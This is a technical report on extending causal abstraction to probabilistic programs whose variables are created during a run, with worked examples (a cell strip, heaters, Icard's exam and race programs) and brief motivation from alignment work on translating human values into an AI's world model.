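# Causal abstraction into models whose variables are created as they run

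## Causal models, probabilistic programs and the question of changing variables

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a finer one. For example, a heating engineer reasons about the temperature of a room and a physicist about the molecules in it, and both can be right about what happens when somebody turns on the radiator. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have used the theory to analyse weather patterns, human brains and deep learning models. The theory's standard definitions assume that each model has a list of variables fixed in advance, but many useful models have no such list. A program that simulates traffic creates variables for each car that turns up, and the next run has different cars. How to extend the theory to such models is an open question. Published work offers partial answers but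 no general definition.

### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a fixed set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that gives the variable's value as a function of the values of the others. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all the mechanisms are satisfied. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, there is exactly one solution.

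In a tug-of-war between Bob and Sue, the variables are Bob's strength, Sue's strength, whether Bob is lazy today, the force with which each of them pulls, and the winner. Sue always pulls at full strength, Bob pulls at half strength when he is lazy, and whoever pulls harder wins. If Bob's strength is 12, Sue's is 10, and Bob is lazy, then in the solution Bob pulls with force 6 and Sue wins.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so the rest of the model responds to the new value. Setting Bob's laziness to "no" raises his pull to 12, and he wins. Setting the pull to 12 directly, say by hitching a winch to Bob's end of the rope, also makes him win, but he is as lazy as before, because laziness is a cause of the pull, not an effect. By contrast, a spectator who saw the rope move with force 12 and did not know about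 the winch would infer that Bob was trying. A causal model distinguishes intervention from observation, and a correct summary of the model must do so too.

### Programs that create variables

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices. One execution of it is a run, and because the choices can differ each time, the program defines a probability distribution over its runs. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum give a short example in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*. The program flips a coin. If it lands heads, the program adds one to the count and flips again, and if it lands tails, the program stops. With a fair coin, the program returns 2 when the flips are heads, heads, tails, which happens with probability 1/8. The probability of any result is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that produce it.

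Half of this program's runs stop after one flip, and only a quarter reach a third flip. The third flip is a created variable, meaning one that exists in some runs but not in others. No finite list of flips made in advance would cover every run.

Goodman and colleagues write the tug-of-war as a program too. Each person's strength comes from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In each match, each person has a 10% chance of being lazy, which halves their contribution, and a team pulls with the sum of its members' contributions. The program draws a person's strength when a run first refers to that person and stores it for later references, so the rules need no list of players. If Bob and Mary beat Sue and Bill, the expected value of Bob's strength rises from 10 to about 11. If instead Bob and two teammates beat a team of six, it rises to about 13. The same rules handle both cases,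 although the first involves four people and the second nine. A Bayes net, the more familiar kind of probabilistic causal model, needs all its variables listed at the start. Goodman and colleagues liken their program to a specification for "infinitely many different Bayes nets".

Programs also support interventions. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* treats an intervention as holding a variable at a chosen value while the program runs. Icard is motivated partly by how people talk about what might have been. Suppose every student at an exam is prepared, meaning that each either brought a pencil or can have one from a stock large enough for everyone who needs one. If five more students had come, would they have been prepared too? They would if some arrangement guarantees as many pencils as students, but perhaps not if the stock was large enough by luck. People can consider this question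 without first deciding how many students there could be.

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, make the same point using the example of a radar screen. The blips don't determine how many aircraft are in the sky, but it still makes sense to ask whether two aircraft would have come dangerously close if there had been five more. "Open-universe" reasoning does not presuppose a fixed, finite set of variables. They observe that theoretical work on causal representation nearly always presupposes such a set.

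### The evidence that people's models are open-ended

The proposal that human thought resembles such programs is called the probabilistic language of thought. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought*, describe a system in which people combine concepts much as they combine words, and the content of each combination is a probability distribution over states of the world. They propose it because human knowledge is both productive, in that people recombine their concepts to describe new situations, and graded, in that their expectations come in degrees.

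Experiments testing the tug-of-war program support its rules about strength and laziness, but they provide much less evidence about whether people create variables as they go. Participants saw the results of small ping-pong tournaments and judged how strong one of the players was. Their average judgments correlated with the program's estimates at r = .98 in one experiment and .97 in a second, where a commentator also revealed that some player had been lazy in a particular match. The median correlations for individual participants were .92 and .86. However, every tournament had a small, known set of players, so a Bayes net written for that tournament would have made the same predictions.

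Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They hypothesized that people build a small model for the situation at hand, containing only what seems relevant, and then reason within it. To imitate this, they had a language model (Llama-3.1-70B) read a story about a sporting event, propose variables and dependencies, and write a probabilistic program. A standard inference procedure then computed the answers from the program. In the third of three experiments, 20 people added remarks that would have changed their own predictions, such as that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle or had taken an energy drink that was just kicking in. Another 20 people judged the nine stories with these additions.

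In the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues also compared human judgments with those of hand-written programs, one for each sport. They could not do this in the third, because a hand-written program with no variable for a pulled muscle cannot take one into account. The synthesised programs matched human judgments better than the same language model answering on its own, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and the gap was widest in the third experiment.

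These results call for caution because the human data were noisy and the system struggled to invent new building blocks. It also could not properly handle an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers supplied a way to express the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better at the task, so the system's advantage over language models alone may not last. The failure of the fixed list does not depend on that advantage. However, the system writes a new program for each story, so new variables appear between one model and the next, not during a run.

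*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for variables that appear in the middle of a run. In this account, a person planning a route through a maze starts with a nearly empty mental picture, imagines a step, looks ahead along the imagined path, and adds an obstacle only when the path is about to meet it. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while tend to drop out. The list of represented objects therefore grows and shrinks within a single simulation.

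Chen and colleagues tested this on data from earlier maze experiments. In two of these, the experimenters hid most of the obstacles, and participants uncovered them by moving the mouse. The just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover had correlations of .88 and .95 with the data, compared with .65 and .74 for a rival model that picks the set of obstacles most worth representing for the plan as a whole. The two models predicted memory for the obstacles about equally well (.95 and .93) and mostly agreed with each other, so among the maze results the uncovering data best distinguish them. Those data record where people looked, which is indirect evidence of what their mental model contained. The team also reports support from a second task, in which people predict where a ball will land after falling through a set of bumpers.

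### Why anyone would relate two models

If people's models are open-ended, so is the vocabulary in which they state what they want. People care about friends, trees and chairs, and hardly anyone has preferences about molecules. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, concludes that people can keep their values even when their knowledge of the low level changes radically, because those values are not defined at that level. But it is harder for somebody else to act on those values using a finer model. For example, an artificial intelligence might predict the future of a room very well with a model that has no variable for a chair. We call the finer model the low-level model, and the coarser one meant to summarise it the high-level model.

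*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) poses the problem in its simplest form. An agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of its model, and then adopts a more accurate model with different states. If a function φ maps each new state to an old one, possibly with some randomness, the agent can score new states with the composition U ∘ φ, which translates a state into the old model and then applies U.

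In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it models as four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. A computer search looked for the φ that let each model best simulate the other. In the best of ten attempts, the ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, and the new middle square mapped to each of the two old middle squares with probability about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end. The method is ad hoc, as its author says, and it covers only models with a finite set of states.

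*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more lifelike example, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The owner's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's model might instead have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. We can recover the owner's variable by finding the diamond's position in the AI's model and checking which of the owner's values covers it. This procedure assumes that there is exactly one diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning such a map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty it discusses.

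The variables that human values depend on cannot always be listed in advance. *The Pointers Problem* argues that what people value is a function of latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly, and that some of these, such as the happiness of ghosts, may match nothing in the world. The essay also assumes that people expand their models lazily, working out a part only when they need it, so someone can value the happiness of a stranger they have never thought about. The variable for that stranger's happiness is implicit in the person's model, although they have never computed it and could not have listed it.

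Under some conditions a translation is guaranteed to exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must make X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when hers can also be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

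This condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about those of another. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result still holds with small errors. The result assumes that the agents agree on a fixed pair of observables, and it compares the two models' predictions without interventions in either.

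### The strip example

The following example, invented for this report, is small enough to check by hand and shows what goes wrong when the variables themselves can change.

The low-level model is a strip of six cells, c₁ to c₆. Each cell starts as 1 (full) or 0 (empty), decided by an independent flip of a fair coin. One step later, a cell is 1 if and only if it was 1 before and at least one of its neighbours was too. An object is an unbroken row of 1s with a 0 or the end of the strip on each side. A lone 1 vanishes because it has no full neighbour, but longer rows survive unchanged because every cell in them has one.

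The high-level model is a probabilistic program. It draws the number of objects N, creates a length Lᵢ for each object from left to right, and outputs M, the number of objects whose length is at least 2. M is therefore the number of objects left after one step. The probabilities for N come from counting states. An object can begin or end at seven places, including the two ends of the strip, and a state with k objects uses 2k of them. This gives 1, 21, 35 and 7 states with 0, 1, 2 and 3 objects, out of 64 in all, so N takes those values with probability 1/64, 21/64, 35/64 and 7/64.

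The program must also draw the lengths with the right probabilities. A single object, for instance, has length 1 in 6 of its 21 possible placements and length 6 in only one. When the program draws lengths this way, M is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 21/64, 38/64 and 5/64, as in the strip. As long as nobody intervenes, the program gives the right probabilities for how many objects there are, how long they are and how many will survive.

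Now let somebody fill cell 3. In the state 110110 there are two objects of length 2. Filling the gap gives 111110, a single object of length 5. N falls from 2 to 1, M falls from 2 to 1, and L₂ no longer exists. The same intervention has quite different effects in other states:

| Cells before | High-level variables before | Cells after filling cell 3 | High-level variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
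| 000000 | N = 0, M = 0 | 001000 | N = 1, L₁ = 1, M = 0 |
| 110000 | N = 1, L₁ = 2, M = 1 | 111000 | N = 1, L₁ = 3, M = 1 |
| 100010 | N = 2, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1, M = 0 | 101010 | N = 3, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1, L₃ = 1, M = 0 |
| 110110 | N = 2, L₁ = 2, L₂ = 2, M = 2 | 111110 | N = 1, L₁ = 5, M = 1 |

In the low-level model, all four rows record the same act, which sets c₃ to 1 and leaves the list of variables unchanged. In the high-level model, the act lengthens an object in one row, creates an object in two others, and merges two objects into one in the last. The usual test of a summary is to intervene on the low-level model, make the matching intervention on the high-level one, and check whether the results agree. This test requires knowing which high-level intervention matches "fill cell 3", but the match depends on the state of the other cells and may involve a variable that exists only before the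 act or only after it. What should "correct summary" mean when interventions change which variables exist?

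## The standard definitions of causal abstraction and where they fix the variables

The standard definitions of a correct summary all build on the test of matching interventions. They differ in which interventions must pass the test and in how freely we may choose the high-level intervention to match a low-level one.

### An example with fixed variables

In a made-up example, the low-level model describes a room with two heaters, A and B, each off (0) or on (1). The temperature T is 15 degrees plus 2 degrees for each heater that is on, so T = 15 + 2A + 2B. A lamp, G, lights up when heater A is on. The high-level model has only two variables: K, the number of heaters that are on, and W, which is "warm" if K is at least 1 and "cold" otherwise.

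The abstraction map τ turns a state of the room into a state of the high-level model. It sets K to A + B, and W to "warm" if T is at least 17. If somebody turns heater A on and heater B off, the temperature is 17, so τ gives K = 1 and W = warm. The matching high-level intervention sets K to 1, and the high-level mechanism also gives W = warm. If somebody opens the windows and holds T at 15 while both heaters are on, τ and the matching high-level intervention both give K = 2 and W = cold.

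The agreement depends on the heaters being equally strong. If heater B added only 1 degree, turning on A alone would give 17 degrees (warm) and turning on B alone would give 16 (cold). Both correspond to setting K to 1, but the high-level model allows only one outcome for that setting.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes a real case in which medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it did harm, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

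### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the test into a definition. Each model comes with a set of allowed interventions, including the empty one, in which nobody does anything. Let P(i) be the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and Q(j) the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if there is an intervention map ω such that

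τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

Here τ(P(i)) is the distribution we get by drawing a low-level state from P(i) and applying τ to it. For example, if each heater is on with probability 1/2 and nobody intervenes, both sides give K the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The map ω must also be surjective and preserve order. Surjectivity means that every allowed high-level intervention matches at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise, the high-level model would describe interventions that nobody could carry out. In the order that ω preserves, one intervention comes below another if the second sets every variable the first sets to the same value, and possibly sets others too.

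An example from Rubenstein and colleagues, adapted to the heaters, shows why the order matters. Suppose heater A is on unless somebody turns it off. Turning B off leaves one heater on, so ω could match this with "set K to 1", and it could match turning both heaters off with "set K to 0". The equation holds in both cases. But somebody who has turned off B can then turn off A, whereas setting K to 0 contradicts having set it to 1, so the requirement to preserve order rules out this ω.

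### Why a loose definition admits odd maps

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation is still too permissive. They give three examples of models that satisfy the definition but are not summaries in any ordinary sense.

Two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each allows only the empty intervention and is certain to end up in one particular state. Let τ map every state of one model to the state in which the other ends up. The equation then holds, and the same construction works in the other direction. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring the high-level model to match whatever probabilities we give to the low-level model's external conditions.

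Another pair of models passes even this stricter test. Both have two switches, X₁ and X₂. In the first model, X₁ controls X₂, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second, the switches are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω match "set X₁ to 1" with "set both switches to 1". Every allowed intervention then produces the same result as its match in the other model, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first, because ω supplies the causal link that the second model lacks.

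In the last example, the high-level model is a copy of the low-level model with an extra switch, so it contains more detail than the model it is supposed to summarise. The variables behave as they do in the low-level model when the switch is on, and arbitrarily when it is off. If τ always maps to states where the switch is on, no test checks how the high-level model behaves when it is off.

These examples motivate τ-abstraction, in which τ determines ω. Here ω matches a low-level intervention to a high-level one if τ maps the set of all low-level states that agree with the first onto exactly the set of high-level states that agree with the second. The low-level set includes states that the mechanisms would never produce. The test excludes low-level interventions that have no high-level match.

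In the heated room, turning A on and B off fixes K at 1 and does not fix W, so it matches "set K to 1". Turning A on without touching B has no counterpart, because K can then be 1 or 2 and no single setting of K allows both values. Setting only the lamp matches the empty intervention. If each of the four variables can be set or left alone, and T is limited to 15, 17 and 19, there are 108 low-level interventions. Sixty of them have a counterpart, and together these 60 cover all 12 high-level interventions.

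A τ-abstraction also requires τ to be surjective, so that it covers every high-level state, which excludes the extra switch. Finally, it requires a surjective map τᵤ from the low-level model's external conditions to those of the high-level model. Write Low(u, i) for the state of the low-level model under conditions u and intervention i, and High for the same function of the high-level model. The requirement is then

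τ(Low(u, i)) = High(τᵤ(u), ω(i)).

The equation can fail even when ω is derived from τ. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, summarised by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, so ω maps this intervention to doing nothing. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy, so the equation fails. The summary is a τ-abstraction only if we forbid interventions on the mass alone. Beckers and Halpern call a τ-abstraction strong if the equation holds for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and these counterparts include every possible high-level intervention.

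### Alignments and constructive abstraction

Nothing so far says where in the low-level model to find a given high-level variable. An alignment does. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers, and it gives a rule for reading each high-level variable off its group. In the heated room, the group for K is {A, B}, the group for W is {T}, and the lamp is left over. Writing π for the reading rules, the alignment induces the abstraction map

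τ(A, B, G, T) = (π_K(A, B), π_W(T)),

and τ induces ω by the rule already given. If the equation then holds, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful definition in practice.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three operations. In the heated room, we first drop the lamp. We then merge A and B into one variable with the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Finally, we merge values, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become K = 1, and 17 and 19 degrees both become "warm".

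Merging values failed when heater B was weaker. Such merging must satisfy what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition, under which two values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on the high-level variables. In their example, an analyst groups two insurance plans as "cheap", although the insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. One company sells four of the good cheap plan for every one of the bad, and another company does the reverse, so a customer with a cheap plan has a 74% chance of approval at the first company and a 26% chance at the second. Xia and Bareinboim keep such groupings usable by letting "set the plan to cheap" stand for a probability distribution over the two plans.

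Geiger and colleagues also generalise interventions to include any edit to a mechanism, such as one that changes the tens digit of a number and leaves the other digits as the old mechanism would have set them. As with ordinary interventions, the edits considered must give the same result in either order if their targets differ, and a later edit to the same target must override an earlier one. Geiger and colleagues also let τ and ω be undefined for some states and interventions.

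Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025) dispute this in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, pointing to systems such as neural networks, where the concepts we want to intervene on need not correspond to separate sets of variables.

### Interchange interventions and approximate agreement

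A neural network has too many possible states for anyone to try every intervention, and most settings of its neurons never occur in practice. Researchers therefore often use interchange interventions, which set variables only to values that some real input produces. They run the model on a base input but give some of its internal variables the values that another input, called the source, produces.

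Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether they are equal. On the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false". On the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, Y₁ is false. Putting this value of Y₁ into the base run makes both variables false, so the answer becomes "true".

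They also built a small neural network by hand to implement the algorithm, with four neurons aligned with Y₁ and another four with Y₂. Copying the first four neurons' activations from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer in the same way that copying Y₁ changes the algorithm's. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. Swapping both variables, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

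Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two models give the same output. It is 100% for the hand-built network, but a middling score may be only weak evidence for an alignment. Suppose we had aligned Y₁ with neurons that record whether the first pair matches but never affect the output. Swapping them would leave the network's output unchanged, which would be correct whenever Y₁ had the same value in both runs. If all shapes are equally likely, a pair matches one time in three, so the accuracy would be 1/9 + 4/9, or about 56%.

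Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers first re-describe a layer's activations with an invertible map, such as a rotation, and then divide the new variables into groups. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. It also reports 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something. Even a perfect score is therefore informative only if researchers limit the maps in advance.

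Most useful summaries are only roughly right, so some definitions measure how far they are from exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) chooses a measure of distance between high-level states and takes the largest distance between the two sides of the equation, over all allowed interventions and external conditions, for the best choice of τᵤ. A distance of zero means that the abstraction is exact. The paper also defines versions that average over external conditions, or over the likely ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F is unlikely to do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

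Geiger and colleagues do not fix the distance, the probabilities of the interventions or the summary statistic. Interchange intervention accuracy is one special case. With the weaker heater B, the high-level model is wrong about W for one of the four heater settings. If an error counts as 1, the worst-case distance is 1 and the average over the four settings is 1/4.

### Where the definitions need a fixed list of variables

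None of this carries over directly to the strip example, in which the high-level program creates one length variable for each object. The first problem is that mechanisms and interventions are defined on a signature, the list of variables and their possible values, and here that list changes with the number of objects. M, the count of surviving objects, depends on one length in a run with one object and on three in a run with three. "Set L₂ to 3" makes sense only in a run with at least two objects, and an interchange intervention on L₂ requires both runs to contain it.

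Geiger and colleagues allow an infinite list of variables, but that is not enough to represent variables created during a run. In their model of a sorting program, every variable exists in every run, and the unused ones hold a blank value.

The abstraction map τ is supposed to output total settings, which give a value to every high-level variable. But while the strip state 110110 yields values for N, L₁, L₂ and M, 111110 yields values only for N, L₁ and M, because it has no L₂. We can still define τ as a function into the set of all possible runs, but the rule that derives ω also depends on which runs agree with "L₂ = 2". If runs without an L₂ do not count as agreeing, then setting L₂ also forces N to be at least 2, as if we had intervened on N too. If they do count, then setting L₂ to 2 is compatible with L₂ not existing.

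On either reading, filling cell 3 has no high-level counterpart. The strip states in which cell 3 is full give runs with one, two or three objects and with several values for every variable, but never a run with no objects. No setting of the high-level variables picks out exactly this set of runs. A τ-abstraction would leave filling cell 3 out of the test. The standard definitions therefore do not determine whether the program correctly predicts what happens when somebody fills a cell.

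Constructive abstraction fails even earlier, because it requires a fixed partition of the cells. Emptying any one cell of 111111 changes L₁, so the group for L₁ must contain all six cells, which leaves none for N or L₂. The variables depend on overlapping sets of cells, which would be a problem even if every run had the same variables. Creating variables adds another problem, because the definition requires each group to be non-empty and the same in every state. The second object occupies cells 4 and 5 in 110110, cells 3 and 4 in 101100, and none in 110000.

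In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, Wentworth observes that when the values of variables determine which variables interact, the partition would have to depend on those values. Wentworth suggests weakening the definition to allow this, but does not work out the details. The review's original example, a fluid as a summary of moving particles, turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. Wentworth tentatively replaced it with one in which the low-level model shuffles some variables at random and the high-level model puts them back in order. Every unshuffled variable then depends on the shuffle, so the variables cannot be partitioned into separate groups.

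Recent work keeps the fixed partition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses it to specify where each high-level variable is represented, which exactness alone does not determine. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) also assigns non-overlapping sets of variables, but requires only that ω respect that assignment, on the view that any further limits should depend on the context.

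It also becomes unclear which order on interventions ω should preserve. By the usual rule, "set L₂ to 3" comes below "set N to 1 and L₂ to 3", because the larger intervention includes the smaller one. But nobody can perform the larger one, since a run with one object has no L₂. The requirement that interventions on different variables give the same result whichever comes first also fails. In a run with one object, we can set N to 2 and then set L₂ to 3, but we cannot set L₂ first because it does not exist yet.

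Finally, surjectivity requires a fixed set of high-level states for τ to cover. A six-cell strip can hold two objects of length 2 with a gap between them. If we set L₁ to 4, the objects and the gap need seven cells, so no strip matches the program's state. Beckers and Halpern describe a similar problem with a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, where the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half can differ by at most 2,500. They solve it by allowing only interventions that set both counts to compatible values.

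For the strip, the compatible values would depend on the run. L₁ can be as high as 6 if there is one object, but only 3 if there is also an object of length 2. If a program has no limit on the number of variables it creates, a low-level model with finitely many states also cannot cover its infinitely many different runs.

Approximate versions of these definitions have all of the same gaps. They also need a distance between high-level states, and it is not obvious how far a run with one object of length 5 is from a run with two objects of length 2.

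Letting ω depend on the low-level state would allow filling cell 3 to lengthen an object in one state and merge two objects in another, but without further conditions it would also make the test worthless. For each state and each low-level act, we could let ω choose the high-level intervention that sets every variable to its value under τ after the act. The two sides would then agree for every act, whatever mechanisms the program had. This construction is not from the literature, but it uses the same trick as Beckers and Halpern's two switches, where ω produces the agreement that the mechanisms should produce.

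Requiring ω to preserve order would exclude such a map. Filling cell 3 is part of filling cells 3 and 4, so both interventions would have to set the high-level variables to the same values, even when their results differ. But creating variables during a run disrupts the order this requirement relies on, so a definition for programs needs either a new order or some other limit on ω.

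## What an intervention does in a program that creates variables

The intervention map ω sends low-level interventions to high-level ones, so we need to know what the high-level interventions are before we ask how to limit ω. In a model with a fixed list of variables, an intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A program has instructions instead of mechanisms, and it may execute the same instruction for many variables in a single run, or for none.

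### Holding a variable fixed throughout a run

Icard defines interventions for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The tape stores infinitely many variables, each holding a whole number, and all but finitely many of them are 0. An intervention holds some of these variables at chosen values for the whole run. It does this by rewriting the program so that it starts by putting those values on the tape and then checks, before each later instruction, whether the instruction would change one of them. If it would, the machine leaves the value alone but otherwise carries on as usual.

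An intervention turns one program into another. *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, a tutorial from the research institute Basis, treats interventions this way and assumes autonomy, meaning that an intervention alters a few parts of the model and leaves the rest unchanged. A program that creates variables can satisfy this assumption and still behave very differently after a small change. For example, if we raise the number that controls a loop, the instructions inside the loop stay the same, but the program executes them for more variables.

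### Five more students

In Icard's exam example, the program first draws M, which is true if some arrangement guarantees enough pencils, and N, the number of students. If M is true, the number of spare pencils C equals N. Otherwise the program draws C at random. For each student i from 1 to N, it then draws Sᵢ, which represents whether the student brought a pencil. There are enough pencils if C is at least the number of students without one. Finally, for each i from 1 to N, the program sets Aᵢ to "yes" if student i is prepared and to "no" otherwise. Sᵢ and Aᵢ also have a third value, 0 or "undefined", which they keep when there is no student i.

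Suppose there are three students, only student 1 brought a pencil, there is no special arrangement, and the stock happens to hold two pencils, so everyone is prepared. To find out what would have happened with five more students, we keep what happened at this exam and hold N at 8. The program draws S₄ to S₈, and the stock is still two, so everyone is prepared only if all five newcomers brought pencils. If each does so with probability 0.1, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Otherwise the stock is too small, nobody receives a pencil from it, and students 2 and 3 are unprepared too. With the special arrangement, C would have risen to 8 along with N, and everyone would have been prepared.

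Knowing only that all the students were prepared is evidence for the arrangement. If the arrangement has a prior probability of 1/2, and without it a stock is large enough one time in ten, this evidence raises the arrangement's probability to 10/11. The probability that five more students would also have been prepared is therefore at least 10/11. Strictly, an intervention holds a variable at a constant, so "five more" is a different intervention for each number of students there might have been.

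Under this definition, holding N at 8 and holding S₂ at "yes" are the same kind of operation, but the first changes which variables exist, while the second changes the value of a variable that exists either way. Icard notes that N "modulates" whether Sᵢ is a relevant part of the simulation, and accepts that the framework does not clearly distinguish the two effects. An arrow in the program's causal graph means only that changing one variable can change another.

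The definition also allows interventions that conflict with N, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose S₇ is held at "no", with the same three students and two spare pencils. There is no student 7, but the program as written compares the stock with the number of all i for which Sᵢ is "no". That number is now three, so students 2 and 3 go without pencils. If the program counted only up to N, the intervention would not affect any of the students. If S₂ is instead held at "undefined", the last loop still runs up to N, so the program gives "yes" for whether student 2 is prepared.

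Ordinary causal models also allow interventions that lead to states the mechanisms would never produce. But here N and S₇ conflict over whether a seventh student exists, and the program has no rule for which takes precedence. One remedy is to allow interventions on Sᵢ only when i is at most N, and to add or remove students only by changing N. The set of allowed interventions then depends on the run, but an exact transformation requires a set fixed in advance.

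### A race that may end early

Even without an intervention, it can be unclear how to count runs in which a variable does not exist. In another of Icard's examples, a tortoise starts at position 1 and a hare at position 0. At each step, the program creates a new pair of position variables, Tₜ and Hₜ. The tortoise moves forward one place, while the hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps one to seven places, each equally likely. The program stops when the hare has caught up, so T₂ and H₂ exist only in races that last at least two steps.

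Icard reports that H₂ is at least T₂ with probability of about .36. We can reproduce the figure by hand. The tortoise is at 2 after one step and at 3 after two. There are three ways for the condition to hold:

- The hare jumps at least two places at the first step, and the race ends there. This has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 6/28.
- It jumps exactly one place (probability 1/28) and then at least two more (6/28).
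- It stays put (3/4) and then jumps at least three places (5/28).

The total is 6/28 + (1/28)(6/28) + (3/4)(5/28), or about 0.356. But in the first case the program never writes H₂ or T₂, so both still hold 0, and those runs count only because 0 is at least 0. Without them the total is about 0.14.

The larger number is the probability that the hare has caught up by the end of step two, but only because the unwritten zeros happen to satisfy the comparison. If we ask instead whether the hare is strictly ahead, H₂ > T₂, the zeros no longer satisfy it and the probability falls to .11, although the animals are level after two steps in only about 3% of races.

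The convention can reverse the direction of a causal effect. Holding H₁ at 1 keeps the hare behind after the first step, so the race always reaches step two. The hare then catches up with probability 6/28, or about .21.

| Treatment of races that end at step one | Probability that H₂ ≥ T₂, no intervention | The same, with H₁ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them, because 0 ≥ 0 | .36 | .21 |
| Count them as failures | .14 | .21 |
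| Leave them out | .18 | .21 |

Icard gives only the first row. The intervention makes H₂ ≥ T₂ less likely on that reading and more likely on the other two. The test for an abstraction compares the probabilities of states in two models, so a definition for programs must specify how to count missing variables, for instance by giving them a special absent value.

Some runs may also never end. The hare averages one place per step, the same speed as the tortoise, and eventually catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise were slightly faster, the hare would have some probability of never catching up, and the probabilities of the final states would sum to less than 1. Exact transformations, as Rubenstein and colleagues define them, relate full probability distributions, so they do not cover this case.

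### Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway

Programs can also violate the composition principle, which says that if doing A would bring about both B and C, then doing A and B together would also bring about C. Causal models in which each variable has a mechanism, usually called structural equation models, obey this principle. This is because the solution after doing A already contains B, so replacing B's mechanism with that same value leaves every equation satisfied.

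Icard gives a counterexample for programs. Alf's neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each like to help him if he were in trouble, unless the other is already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody there, gets ready and goes. The program has five variables, all initially 0: Alf is in trouble (A), Bea goes to help (B), Cam goes to help (C), Bea intends to help (D) and Cam intends to help (E).

1. If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1.
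2. If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to D.
4. Set C to E.

If we hold A at 1, so that Alf is in trouble, both neighbours form the intention in lines 1 and 2, and both go. If we also hold B at 1, so that Bea helps, line 2 does nothing because B is already 1 when the program reaches it, and Cam stays at home.

Icard considers this an advantage because both conditionals sound true in English and no existing account of counterfactuals could accommodate both. Splitting B into two variables, for whether Bea is there at the start and whether she gets there in the end, restores composition, but the model then includes times that the English sentences don't mention.

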